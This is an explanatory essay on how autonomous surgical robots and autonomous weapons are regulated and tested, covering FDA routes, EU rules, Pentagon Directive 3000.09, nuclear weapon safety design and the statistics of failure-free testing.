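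The FDA does not always require clinical data, and the amount depends on what is new. Intuitive Surgical supplied only bench tests for new networking hardware on its da Vinci system, according to Innolitics' *K202968* (2020), a summary of the clearance. Staff could use the connection to read system logs but not to control the instruments. Intuitive used existing patient records to support removing a precaution about prostate cancer surgery from da Vinci's label. Innolitics' *da Vinci Xi Surgical System (IS4000); da Vinci X Surgical System (IS4200)* reports that, in the main analysis of 24,350 patients, overall survival after robotic surgery was non-inferior to that after non-robotic surgery, meaning no worse by more than a preset margin. Such records can cover far more patients than most trials, but surgeons may choose different kinds of patients for robotic and non-robotic surgery, and a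 new robot has no such records.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA groups devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). These device classes are separate from the software classes. A new surgical robot generally takes one of three routes to market.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device, called a predicate, is already legally on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. Any technical differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. |
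| De Novo classification | The device has low or moderate risk but no predicate | General rules, plus any special controls written for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Scientific evidence about the device itself, usually including a clinical trial, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. |

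Medtronic used the 510(k) route to widen the permitted uses of its Hugo robot in November 2026. The newly covered operations, which include gallbladder removal and hernia repair, total about 3.5 million a year in the United States, according to Medtronic (2026). Virtual Incision took the De Novo route for a miniature robot that helps surgeons remove part of the colon. The special controls included clinical testing, and hospitals and surgeons must complete device-specific training, according to Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024). A De Novo decision creates a predicate, so a competitor with a similar robot can then use the 510(k) route.

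The company with the suturing robot would probably like to name a remote-controlled robot as its predicate, since surgeons already sew bowel with those. The FDA could well refuse, because the surgeon's hand makes each stitch with a remote-controlled robot. The new robot raises different questions of safety, namely whether a model can find the tissue edge and whether a surgeon can stop a bad stitch in time. If the FDA did refuse, the company would need a De Novo decision or premarket approval. Agler warns developers that added autonomy can move a class II device to premarket approval, and recommends that they contact the FDA early.

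Autonomy doesn't always have this effect. Moon Surgical's Maestro, which Agler uses as an example, has a 510(k) number even though it recognises surgical instruments in the camera's view and moves the camera by itself to keep them centred. A misplaced camera can cost the surgeon sight of the instruments at a critical moment, but it doesn't drive a needle into tissue, so the difference in regulatory treatment makes sense.

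### Why critics think likeness is a poor test

The surgeons' society SAGES (2025) argues that regulators designed the existing device classes for products with fixed functions, not for machines that combine hardware with AI. It also says that validated, clinically relevant performance measures are lacking. Without an agreed measure of how well a robot sews, it is hard to tell whether one robot is as good as another.

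A further problem with learned software is that two robots can have the same intended use, arm and type of neural network but behave differently because one company trained its network on slim patients and the other on a wider range. The similarities that are easiest to document are then a poor guide to performance. The FDA can also ask for performance data, so the problem is a reason for better tests within the 510(k) route, not necessarily for abolishing it.

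Small differences can also add up when each device becomes the predicate for the next. Suppose each new version leaks 10% more often than the last, and each comparison is too small to detect the change. If the first version leaks in 5% of operations, the fifth update leaks in 5% × 1.1⁵, or about 8%. A direct comparison with the first version might have caught the increase. The Institute of Medicine made a broader criticism in 2011. It advised the FDA to replace the 510(k) route because similarity to an older device doesn't establish that either device is safe.

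Some industry lawyers think the FDA already asks for too much. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) complain that the agency now clears new surgical robots for particular operations rather than as general tools, almost as if the robots were treatments responsible for long-term results. Their argument is reasonable for a remote-controlled robot, since the surgeon's choices affect those results at least as much as the tool does, but it is weaker for a robot that places the stitches itself.

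### Updates after clearance

A learned model can improve as it trains on more operations, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for certain changes in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the agency later issued final guidance on using them for AI-enabled devices.

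In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the suturing robot, the maker might plan to retrain the edge-finding model every six months on new images. It would commit to testing each version on the same 2,000 images, which it never uses for training, and to releasing the version only if the error rate doesn't rise overall or in any important group, such as patients with inflamed bowels. If a version fails, the old one would stay in use.

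The company can then release updates that pass, without another submission. It can't use the plan to let the robot operate on blood vessels, because that would be a new intended use. When a competitor names the robot as a predicate, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. This limits drift from one device to the next, but the robot itself can still drift if the company compares each update only with the previous version.

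A faulty update can injure more patients when more hospitals receive it. Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to Intuitive's figures in MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. At that volume, an update to every robot that added a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury to each procedure would injure about 310 people in a year. The company could reduce that number by releasing the update to a few hospitals first and waiting long enough for complications such as leaks to appear.

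### The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should include in their submissions. An American hospital first used a robot for a hip replacement in 1992, but this appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, according to an insurer's summary, Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a company that does not follow it has to persuade reviewers that another method is as good.

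The FDA's 50-page draft guidance covers system stability and latency, instrument motion and position control, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Latency is the delay between a command and the machine's response, during which an instrument keeps moving, as the needle does after the surgeon presses the pedal. A position error has a similar result, because the instrument is not where the surgeon thinks it is or where the software calculates it to be. Near a large blood vessel, either can cause a serious injury even if every component works as designed.

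Cybersecurity belongs on the list because someone who gains access to the robot could change its settings or shut it down mid-operation. A separate FDA document, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, sets out the design, labelling and paperwork that the agency recommends for any device with such risks. Clinical results also depend on training, so good results from expert surgeons in a trial may not apply to a hospital where staff have had one day of training.

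The FDA's draft guidance covers remote-controlled robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. Medmarc reports that it excludes autonomous robots and robots whose surgeon sits outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of the recommendations may be relevant to both. The suturing robot probably falls outside the scope because it places the stitches by itself, even though a surgeon supervises it. The guidance is therefore clearest about the robots the FDA has the most experience with.

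According to an FDA discussion paper reproduced by FDAnews (2015), no product then on the market performed minimally invasive surgical tasks autonomously, so the FDA did not call any of them surgical robots. Developers of autonomous machines have to borrow from other guidance. One candidate is the FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices, which measure something in a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the draft version covered sensor performance, response delays, the parts that deliver treatment, and testing from the laboratory to human patients. An autonomous suturing robot has similar parts, but it tracks moving tissue instead of a quantity such as blood pressure.

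The Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade group, wrote to the FDA on 23 November 2026 asking it to make its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices more risk-based and less prescriptive, Targeted News Service reports. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation. Alignment should be uncontroversial, since requiring different tests of the same software in two documents adds cost without making anyone safer. Limiting the cybersecurity requirements deserves more caution because one vulnerability can be present in every robot of a given model.

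The final text may come fairly soon. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI and surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. But the listing doesn't guarantee a date. According to MedTech Dive, the 2026 list put final guidance on AI software and on usability information in a group that the FDA would finish only if it had the resources.

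### What remains open for autonomous robots

The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026 on the robots that the draft leaves out. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to share their experience and help the agency weigh benefits against risks. According to Medmarc, the planned topics included terminology, the main technical issues and future policy. Terminology matters in practice because the suturing robot's maker can't fully rely on the new guidance if the FDA counts the robot as autonomous, but perhaps can if the FDA counts it as supervised.

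The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, and in August it announced a discussion paper on the subject (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes grading risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Because nobody can test every possible input, makers would test a device's competence, roughly as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, and then confirm its performance under realistic clinical conditions. If the suturing robot used a generative model to plan its stitches, it would rank high on both independence and the severity of possible errors.

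The FDA is weighing whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). That could be reasonable for software that drafts clinic letters, because a doctor can correct a bad letter. It is much riskier for a robot that sews bowel, since monitoring detects a leak only after it has injured someone. The approach would also depend on companies doing the monitoring. RAPS reports that one group commenting on an earlier FDA draft about AI devices objected that it encouraged monitoring but did not require it.

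### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority), rather than a central regulator like the FDA, checks the maker's technical file and quality system. The maker must show that the device meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements, and must support this with a clinical evaluation. The maker can use data from an equivalent device, meaning one similar enough technically, biologically and clinically that there would be no clinically significant difference between the two.

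The regulation has four main classes of device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Surgical robots are often in class IIb. A treatment device goes into class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. The maker of the suturing robot would have to settle with its notified body whether finding the edge of the bowel counts as diagnosis. Once the robot is on sale, the maker must keep collecting data and must report serious incidents, within ten days if a patient has died.

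The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. The suturing robot's model meets that test. Its maker would have to manage risks, check that the training data are relevant and representative, keep automatic logs, and show adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have to design the robot so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and stop it safely. Much as with an American change control plan, an update that the maker specified at the first assessment doesn't trigger a new one under the Act.

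These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date, previously 2 August 2027, is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and the original Act put medical devices in this group. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed applying most of the Act's high-risk duties to medical devices only through rules made under device law. Makers would then follow one set of rules instead of two, but the protections for human oversight would depend on what the Commission wrote into those rules.

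The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This excludes software that selects targets for an air-defence battery, regardless of how many people it could kill. A suturing robot sold to civilian hospitals remains covered even if an army hospital buys one.

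## What must be shown before a weapon may act on its own

Armed forces mostly certify their own weapons. No outside agency like the FDA examines an American missile before it enters service. The people who judge whether it is safe, lawful and reliable work for the department that wants to use it, and most of their findings stay secret.

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies to a square of countryside five kilometres on each side, searches it for 20 minutes, and attacks any tank it finds, with nobody watching. Before soldiers may launch it in a war, its developers must satisfy a safety board, military lawyers, testers and some of the most senior officials in the Pentagon.

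### Safety boards

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have boards that review the safety of new munitions. The Navy set up its board after a rocket launched accidentally on the aircraft carrier Forrestal in 1967 and started a fire that killed 134 sailors. Developers bring the board their design, hazard analyses and test results, usually several times, and the board can withhold its endorsement until they fix a problem.

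For the tank drone, much of the review would concern the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. The military's design standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent locks, each opened by a different force. One lock might open when a catapult launches the drone, and the other after ten seconds of fast airflow. Dropping the crate off a truck produces a jolt but no airflow, so the warhead stays safe. The chance that the fuze arms before launch may not exceed one in a million.

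These locks keep the warhead from exploding in its crate, but they would not stop the drone from diving at a school bus, because both locks would then open as designed. The boards also examine software, and the Navy's has a panel for it, but their methods developed around explosives. Engineers can list the jolts and temperatures a crate will undergo far more completely than the objects a drone will encounter.

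### Legal review

Military lawyers check whether the law of war permits the weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review every new weapon. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own rules have required such reviews since 1974. The lawyers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether its design causes needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that soldiers can't direct it at a particular military target or can't limit its effects.

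The tank drone could well pass, but only for its intended use. Suppose it mistakes one tractor in 50 for a tank. It may never encounter a tractor in an empty desert, but over farmland with 100 tractors, it has an 87% chance of mistaking at least one for a tank, if the errors are independent. The lawyer therefore needs the engineers' error rates for each kind of terrain. If nobody has measured the rate over farmland, the lawyer has no sound basis for approving the drone's use there.

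Modified weapons also need legal review. If engineers retrain the model that recognises tanks, the lawyer can't tell from its code how it will behave, just as with the suturing robot, and has to wait for new tests or rely on old ones that may no longer apply.

### Directive 3000.09: human judgment and testing

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 adds rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It is best known for requiring that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government told a UN meeting in 2018 that no single level suits every situation, and that judgment over the use of force is not the same as manual control of the weapon.

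A commander who knows the drone's limits, chooses the square and the 20 minutes, and checks that no farmers are working there has exercised some judgment, even though nobody will see the tank before the drone hits it. Officials decide case by case whether that is enough. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, nor does it appear in the 2023 text. A Pentagon official who says that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions is describing a practice that the department could change without violating the directive.

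A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If the enemy jams the tank drone's radio, no operator can give it input, so it has to break off. But if the enemy feeds it false satellite signals, the drone may leave the square while its software still places it inside. It would then neither break off nor request input, so the developers need a second way of measuring position, such as matching the ground below to a stored map.

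Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. For the drone, test crews could build plywood tanks, hide real ones under hay and park others beside civilian lorries. Testers must also look for unplanned behaviour, such as two drones repeatedly swerving to avoid each other and drifting towards a village.

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. When developers change the software, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. If an update adds a new mode, such as one in which the drone circles after losing its radio link, the Pentagon's test office can order tests of that mode. If the update changes how the drone moves between modes, the whole weapon may need retesting. The directive also requires AI-enabled weapons to be quick to reprogram, so that engineers can correct bad behaviour soon after they discover it. But every quick correction could break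 something else, and the pressure to skip the retest will be greatest when the fault is urgent.

### Directive 3000.09: senior review

The tank drone then needs approval from three officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding, which means any operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
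| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, training and doctrine show that operators can exercise it |
| Risk of failure | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failure, and the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety and security features are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
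| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A final legal review is complete |

The drone needs both approvals again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. If the Army later wanted to use it against supply trucks, which look much more like civilian vehicles than tanks do, the approval for tanks would probably not cover that use.

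The directive gives no maximum rate of wrongful engagements. Officials need "sufficient confidence" that failures are rare, and testing should be stricter when a wrongful engagement could do more harm. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. A single number for all weapons would make little sense, since a drone over an empty sea needs less discrimination than one over a town. But without a published number for any weapon, outsiders can't tell whether a review was strict or lenient.

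Four groups of weapons do not need the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. The third is similar weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Weapons in the second and third groups may select only materiel as targets, such as missiles and drones, so a supervised gun that selected people would need the review. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against materiel.

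The air-defence battery falls into the second group when an officer is ready to abort, although it still needs testing, a safety review and a legal review. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles since about 1980, and no officer could approve every shot against a dozen missiles at once. But the exemption exists because the officer can intervene, and these weapons leave the least time to do so.

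The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, but a December 2024 law requires yearly reports to Congress on approvals and waivers.

Nobody outside the government knows how hard the review is to pass. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When a Pentagon official was asked in January 2023 whether any had, he or she declined to discuss individual weapons. Developers may have decided against autonomous designs because the review was daunting, or may have classified their weapons as semi-autonomous to avoid it. Some weapons may also have gone through the review in secret.

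The 2023 revision didn't tighten the limits much. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, called it "not a major policy change" and said it banned no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revision added a flowchart, and a working group that advises the services on whether a weapon needs review. A February 2023 analysis by Breaking Defense concluded that the revision turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. That matters for safety because a project team can more easily ignore a rule when nobody is sure how to apply it.

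### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are one case where a military treats failure as almost intolerable. Their designers must ensure that a weapon always detonates when the president orders it and never detonates otherwise, two requirements known as "always" and "never."

In 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation. In normal conditions, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For 4,000 weapons, the chance that any of them ever detonates this way is then at most 1 in 250,000. The limit for each accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, is one in a million. A separate rule covers the conventional explosive that starts the nuclear reaction. If a bullet sets it off at one point, the chance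 of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT may not exceed one in a million.

Designers cannot test a weapon in a million bomber crashes, so they rely on physical principles that they can analyse. They enclose the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that blocks electrical energy. Energy can pass through only at the strong links, which are sturdy switches that stay open in a crash or fire and close only when they receive a particular signal. In a typical design, the signal is a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds, which allows about 17 million combinations, and one wrong pulse can lock the switch. A damaged cable might send a surge of current, but it is very unlikely to send the right sequence. A weapon usually has two strong links, one that needs a signal showing human intent and another that needs evidence of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a missile.

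A hot enough fire will destroy any switch. Designers therefore add weak links, which are components that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail early. Suppose the strong links hold up to 600°C, and a capacitor that stores the firing charge fails permanently at 300°C. As a fire heats them together, the capacitor fails first, so the weapon can no longer detonate when a strong link fails. This works only if the parts are close enough to heat up together. If a jet of flame hits the strong links while the capacitor stays cool, the strong links could fail first.

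If each of the two strong-link switches had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously in an accident, both would fail together in one accident in a million, provided the failures were independent. A single crushing blow could defeat two identical switches, so designers give them different mechanisms and signals. The switches also make the weapon slightly less likely to work when it should. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to close when needed, about 1 weapon in 500 would be a dud because of them.

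Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against one disturbed or disloyal officer, but much less against a false order that both officers believe. It doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch alone.

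Autonomous weapons can use only part of this approach. The tank drone's fuze already has two independent locks. But a strong link only has to recognise 24 pulses that engineers chose because nothing else resembles them, while a tank sends no unique signal and a tractor can look like a tank. A nuclear weapon also has a safe state in almost every accident, which is not to detonate.

### The changes of 2026

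The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. According to NDTV, the doctrine's chapter on the future foresees AI that initiates actions and says the military may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of war and rivals' advances in AI. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. That left them to other documents, most obviously Directive 3000.09.

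The White House's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity. A December 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but doesn't require it to tell the public. People outside the government therefore can't be sure whether the 2023 rules still apply to the tank drone.

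The memorandum gives some idea of what an update would have to include. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system keeps performing outside the conditions its designers intended, which is difficult for a learned model. A controllable system is one whose outcomes people can monitor and correct. Once a missile is in its final dive, people see the outcome too late to correct it, so control has to apply to the launch decision or the next missile. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI by early October, to be published only where appropriate.

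Another clause bars any company from having the power to disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a vendor from switching off a battery's software during an attack, but it also means that a vendor who finds a dangerous fault must wait for officials to agree before shutting the software down. The military therefore needs someone who can answer such a warning within hours.

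The counter-drone memorandum, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, goes further in practice because it changes deadlines. Besides weighing the risk of delay, officials who approve counter-drone weapons must use earlier approvals and test data for comparable decisions, and grant interim approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. If they refuse a request, they must explain why in writing to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If they don't act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need.

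The services also may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule is sensible when the Air Force wants to buy a net-firing gun that the Army has already examined. It is riskier when something outside the weapon changes. Suppose a board clears a gun for a desert base, and a commander then wants the same gun for a base beside a motorway, where missed shots would land among cars. The board should count that as a different use, but a busy official with a 30-day deadline might not.

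The memorandum's effect is larger than it looks because supervised counter-drone weapons that defend bases are usually exempt from the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Much of the remaining checking of those weapons happens in the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to shorten.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mostly concern lawyers. The new version removes the role of a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal support, and sends completed reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. It also drops a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a review before fielding. These changes give the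 task force, whose job is to get these weapons into use, a larger part in handling the reviews, though they may only be an office reorganisation.

Not every change loosened a check. A Pentagon instruction on software that took effect on 8 September treats all AI-generated code as unverified and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If an AI coding tool rewrote the part of the tank drone's software that keeps it inside its square, an engineer would have to read and approve the new code before anyone loaded it.

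### The Senate's proposed rules

A directive is only a department's policy, and the department can rewrite it. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar rules into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing senior review into law. It would also say more about what human judgment requires:

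- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and end its attack.
- The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A strict supervision requirement might still rule out the tank drone as the Army imagined it, because nobody could stop an attack once the enemy had jammed the radio. The Army could answer that a timer counts as a means of termination, or that a commander supervises by choosing the square. Unless Congress settles the question, the Pentagon would be left to interpret a rule meant to constrain it.

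The draft would create an incident repository, a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be its most useful part. Suppose a drone locks on to a tractor during an exercise and an operator aborts. Today the unit may fix its own procedures and tell nobody, while another unit takes an identical drone to war. The second unit would learn of the problem from a shared record, as long as crews didn't expect punishment for reporting.

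The draft would also ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for such decisions, so the ban would mainly stop a later administration from quietly dropping the promise. The ban doesn't cover AI that chooses targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. A president who had minutes to choose from options prepared by software would still make the decision, but would have little chance to check the software.

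A committee draft binds nobody until both houses of Congress and the president approve it. The bill was still unfinished on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust guardrails. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) was still tracking the bill on 17 November, so it was unclear then whether the Senate's rules would become law. If the final bill omits them, they have a good chance of returning, because Democrats won both houses in November and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate draft largely follows, is in line to chair the committee from January.

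### The test office

Under the Senate's draft, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. Congress created this office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate weapons they wanted to buy. Under Directive 3000.09, the office already approves the test plans of the largest programmes, judges whether weapons under its oversight meet testing standards, and sets rules for collecting data after fielding.

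The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Defenders of the cuts argue that the office duplicates testing the services already do. There is surely some duplication, but a second test by someone outside the Army is useful when an Army tester would have to tell their own employer that its new drone attacks tractors. The Senate's draft would also give the office more to check, while the budget request would leave it far less money.

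### How the United Kingdom does it

British rules resemble the American ones but put more weight on argument. Under the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, the developer of a weapon must produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. For the tank drone, the developer might claim that it will not attack outside its square, and cite the timer, the two ways of measuring position, and the tests with false satellite signals as support. A reviewer can challenge each step of the argument, for instance by asking whether the stored map still matches the ground after snow.

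A safety case is weak evidence on its own, because someone who sets out to argue that a weapon is safe can usually write a convincing argument whether or not it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that destroyed it.

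The United Kingdom belongs to the 1977 treaty, so Article 36 requires it to review new weapons, and military lawyers carry out these reviews. Its 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy also commits the government to keeping nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. Ministry of Defence rules published in 2024 require teams to manage an AI system's ethical risks throughout its life, and the main parts of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for this.

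British policy therefore rejects weapons with no appropriate human involvement, while the American directive bans no kind of weapon outright. The practical difference may be small, because "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and the commander who chooses the tank drone's square could claim to meet either standard. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. The American definition has faults, but developers can at least use it to tell when the extra review begins.

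### The argument over speed

The Pentagon argues for speed because slow approval also kills people. Small drones are cheap and change within weeks, and a base that waits months for permission to use a jammer is defenceless in the meantime. "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote in the corrected memorandum that Vincent obtained. Bondar and Mande of CSIS argue more broadly that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. They propose experimenting in American training exercises and systematically studying where the machines fail, which wouldn't require anyone to drop a safety review.

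Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the June memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Critics think this leaves too few safeguards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, describes the memorandum's promises on rights and civil liberties as lip service. Before anyone proposed to speed up the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch had called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

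The best evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own rules comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey, published in October 2026, of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps teach the principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill more.

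Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles also come from a memo, not a binding instruction. But Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring before an autonomous weapon enters service, and an official who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen has probably not budgeted for it. The empty posts also weaken the claim that bureaucracy causes the delays, because reviews take longer when few people know how to do them.

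The argument for speed is strongest for weapons like the jammer, where the threat is already overhead and a mistake does limited damage. It is weaker for the tank drone, because the Army can use other weapons against tanks while testers finish, and an attack on the wrong target would kill people who were in no danger before the drone arrived.

The next test will be the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for the military's drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants it working by 1 October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, project leaders Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the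 military buys in quantity.

Combat would soon show whether the tank drone can hit tanks, but it is a poor way to learn how often the drone hits tractors, because troops may never reach the wreck to check. Under the 2023 directive, operational use of a prototype counts as fielding, but exercises and experiments don't. West and Strasiser could therefore enter the drone in an exercise without the second set of approvals. They would need all three approvals in that set before its first combat mission, unless the deputy secretary waived them.

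## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

Much of the evidence that a surgical robot or an autonomous weapon is safe comes from tests in which nothing went badly wrong. How low a failure rate these tests can support depends mainly on how many were run. Some of the rates that safety engineers aim for are so low that nobody could ever run enough tests to support them.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

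Suppose the suturing robot causes a fatal leak in a fraction p of operations, and each operation is independent of the rest. The chance of one operation without a fatal leak is 1 − p, so the chance of n such operations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence need n to be large enough that a robot this bad would get through all n operations by luck at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

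Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is very close to −p, so n must be at least about 3/p.

The company therefore needs about 30,000 operations without a fatal leak to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. A trial of 300 patients without a fatal leak supports only a claim of 1 in 100. The target for airliners is one failure in a billion hours, which would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A single fatal leak during the robot's test would raise the requirement from 30,000 operations to about 47,000. If engineers then changed the software, strictly they should start counting again, because they would be testing a new robot.

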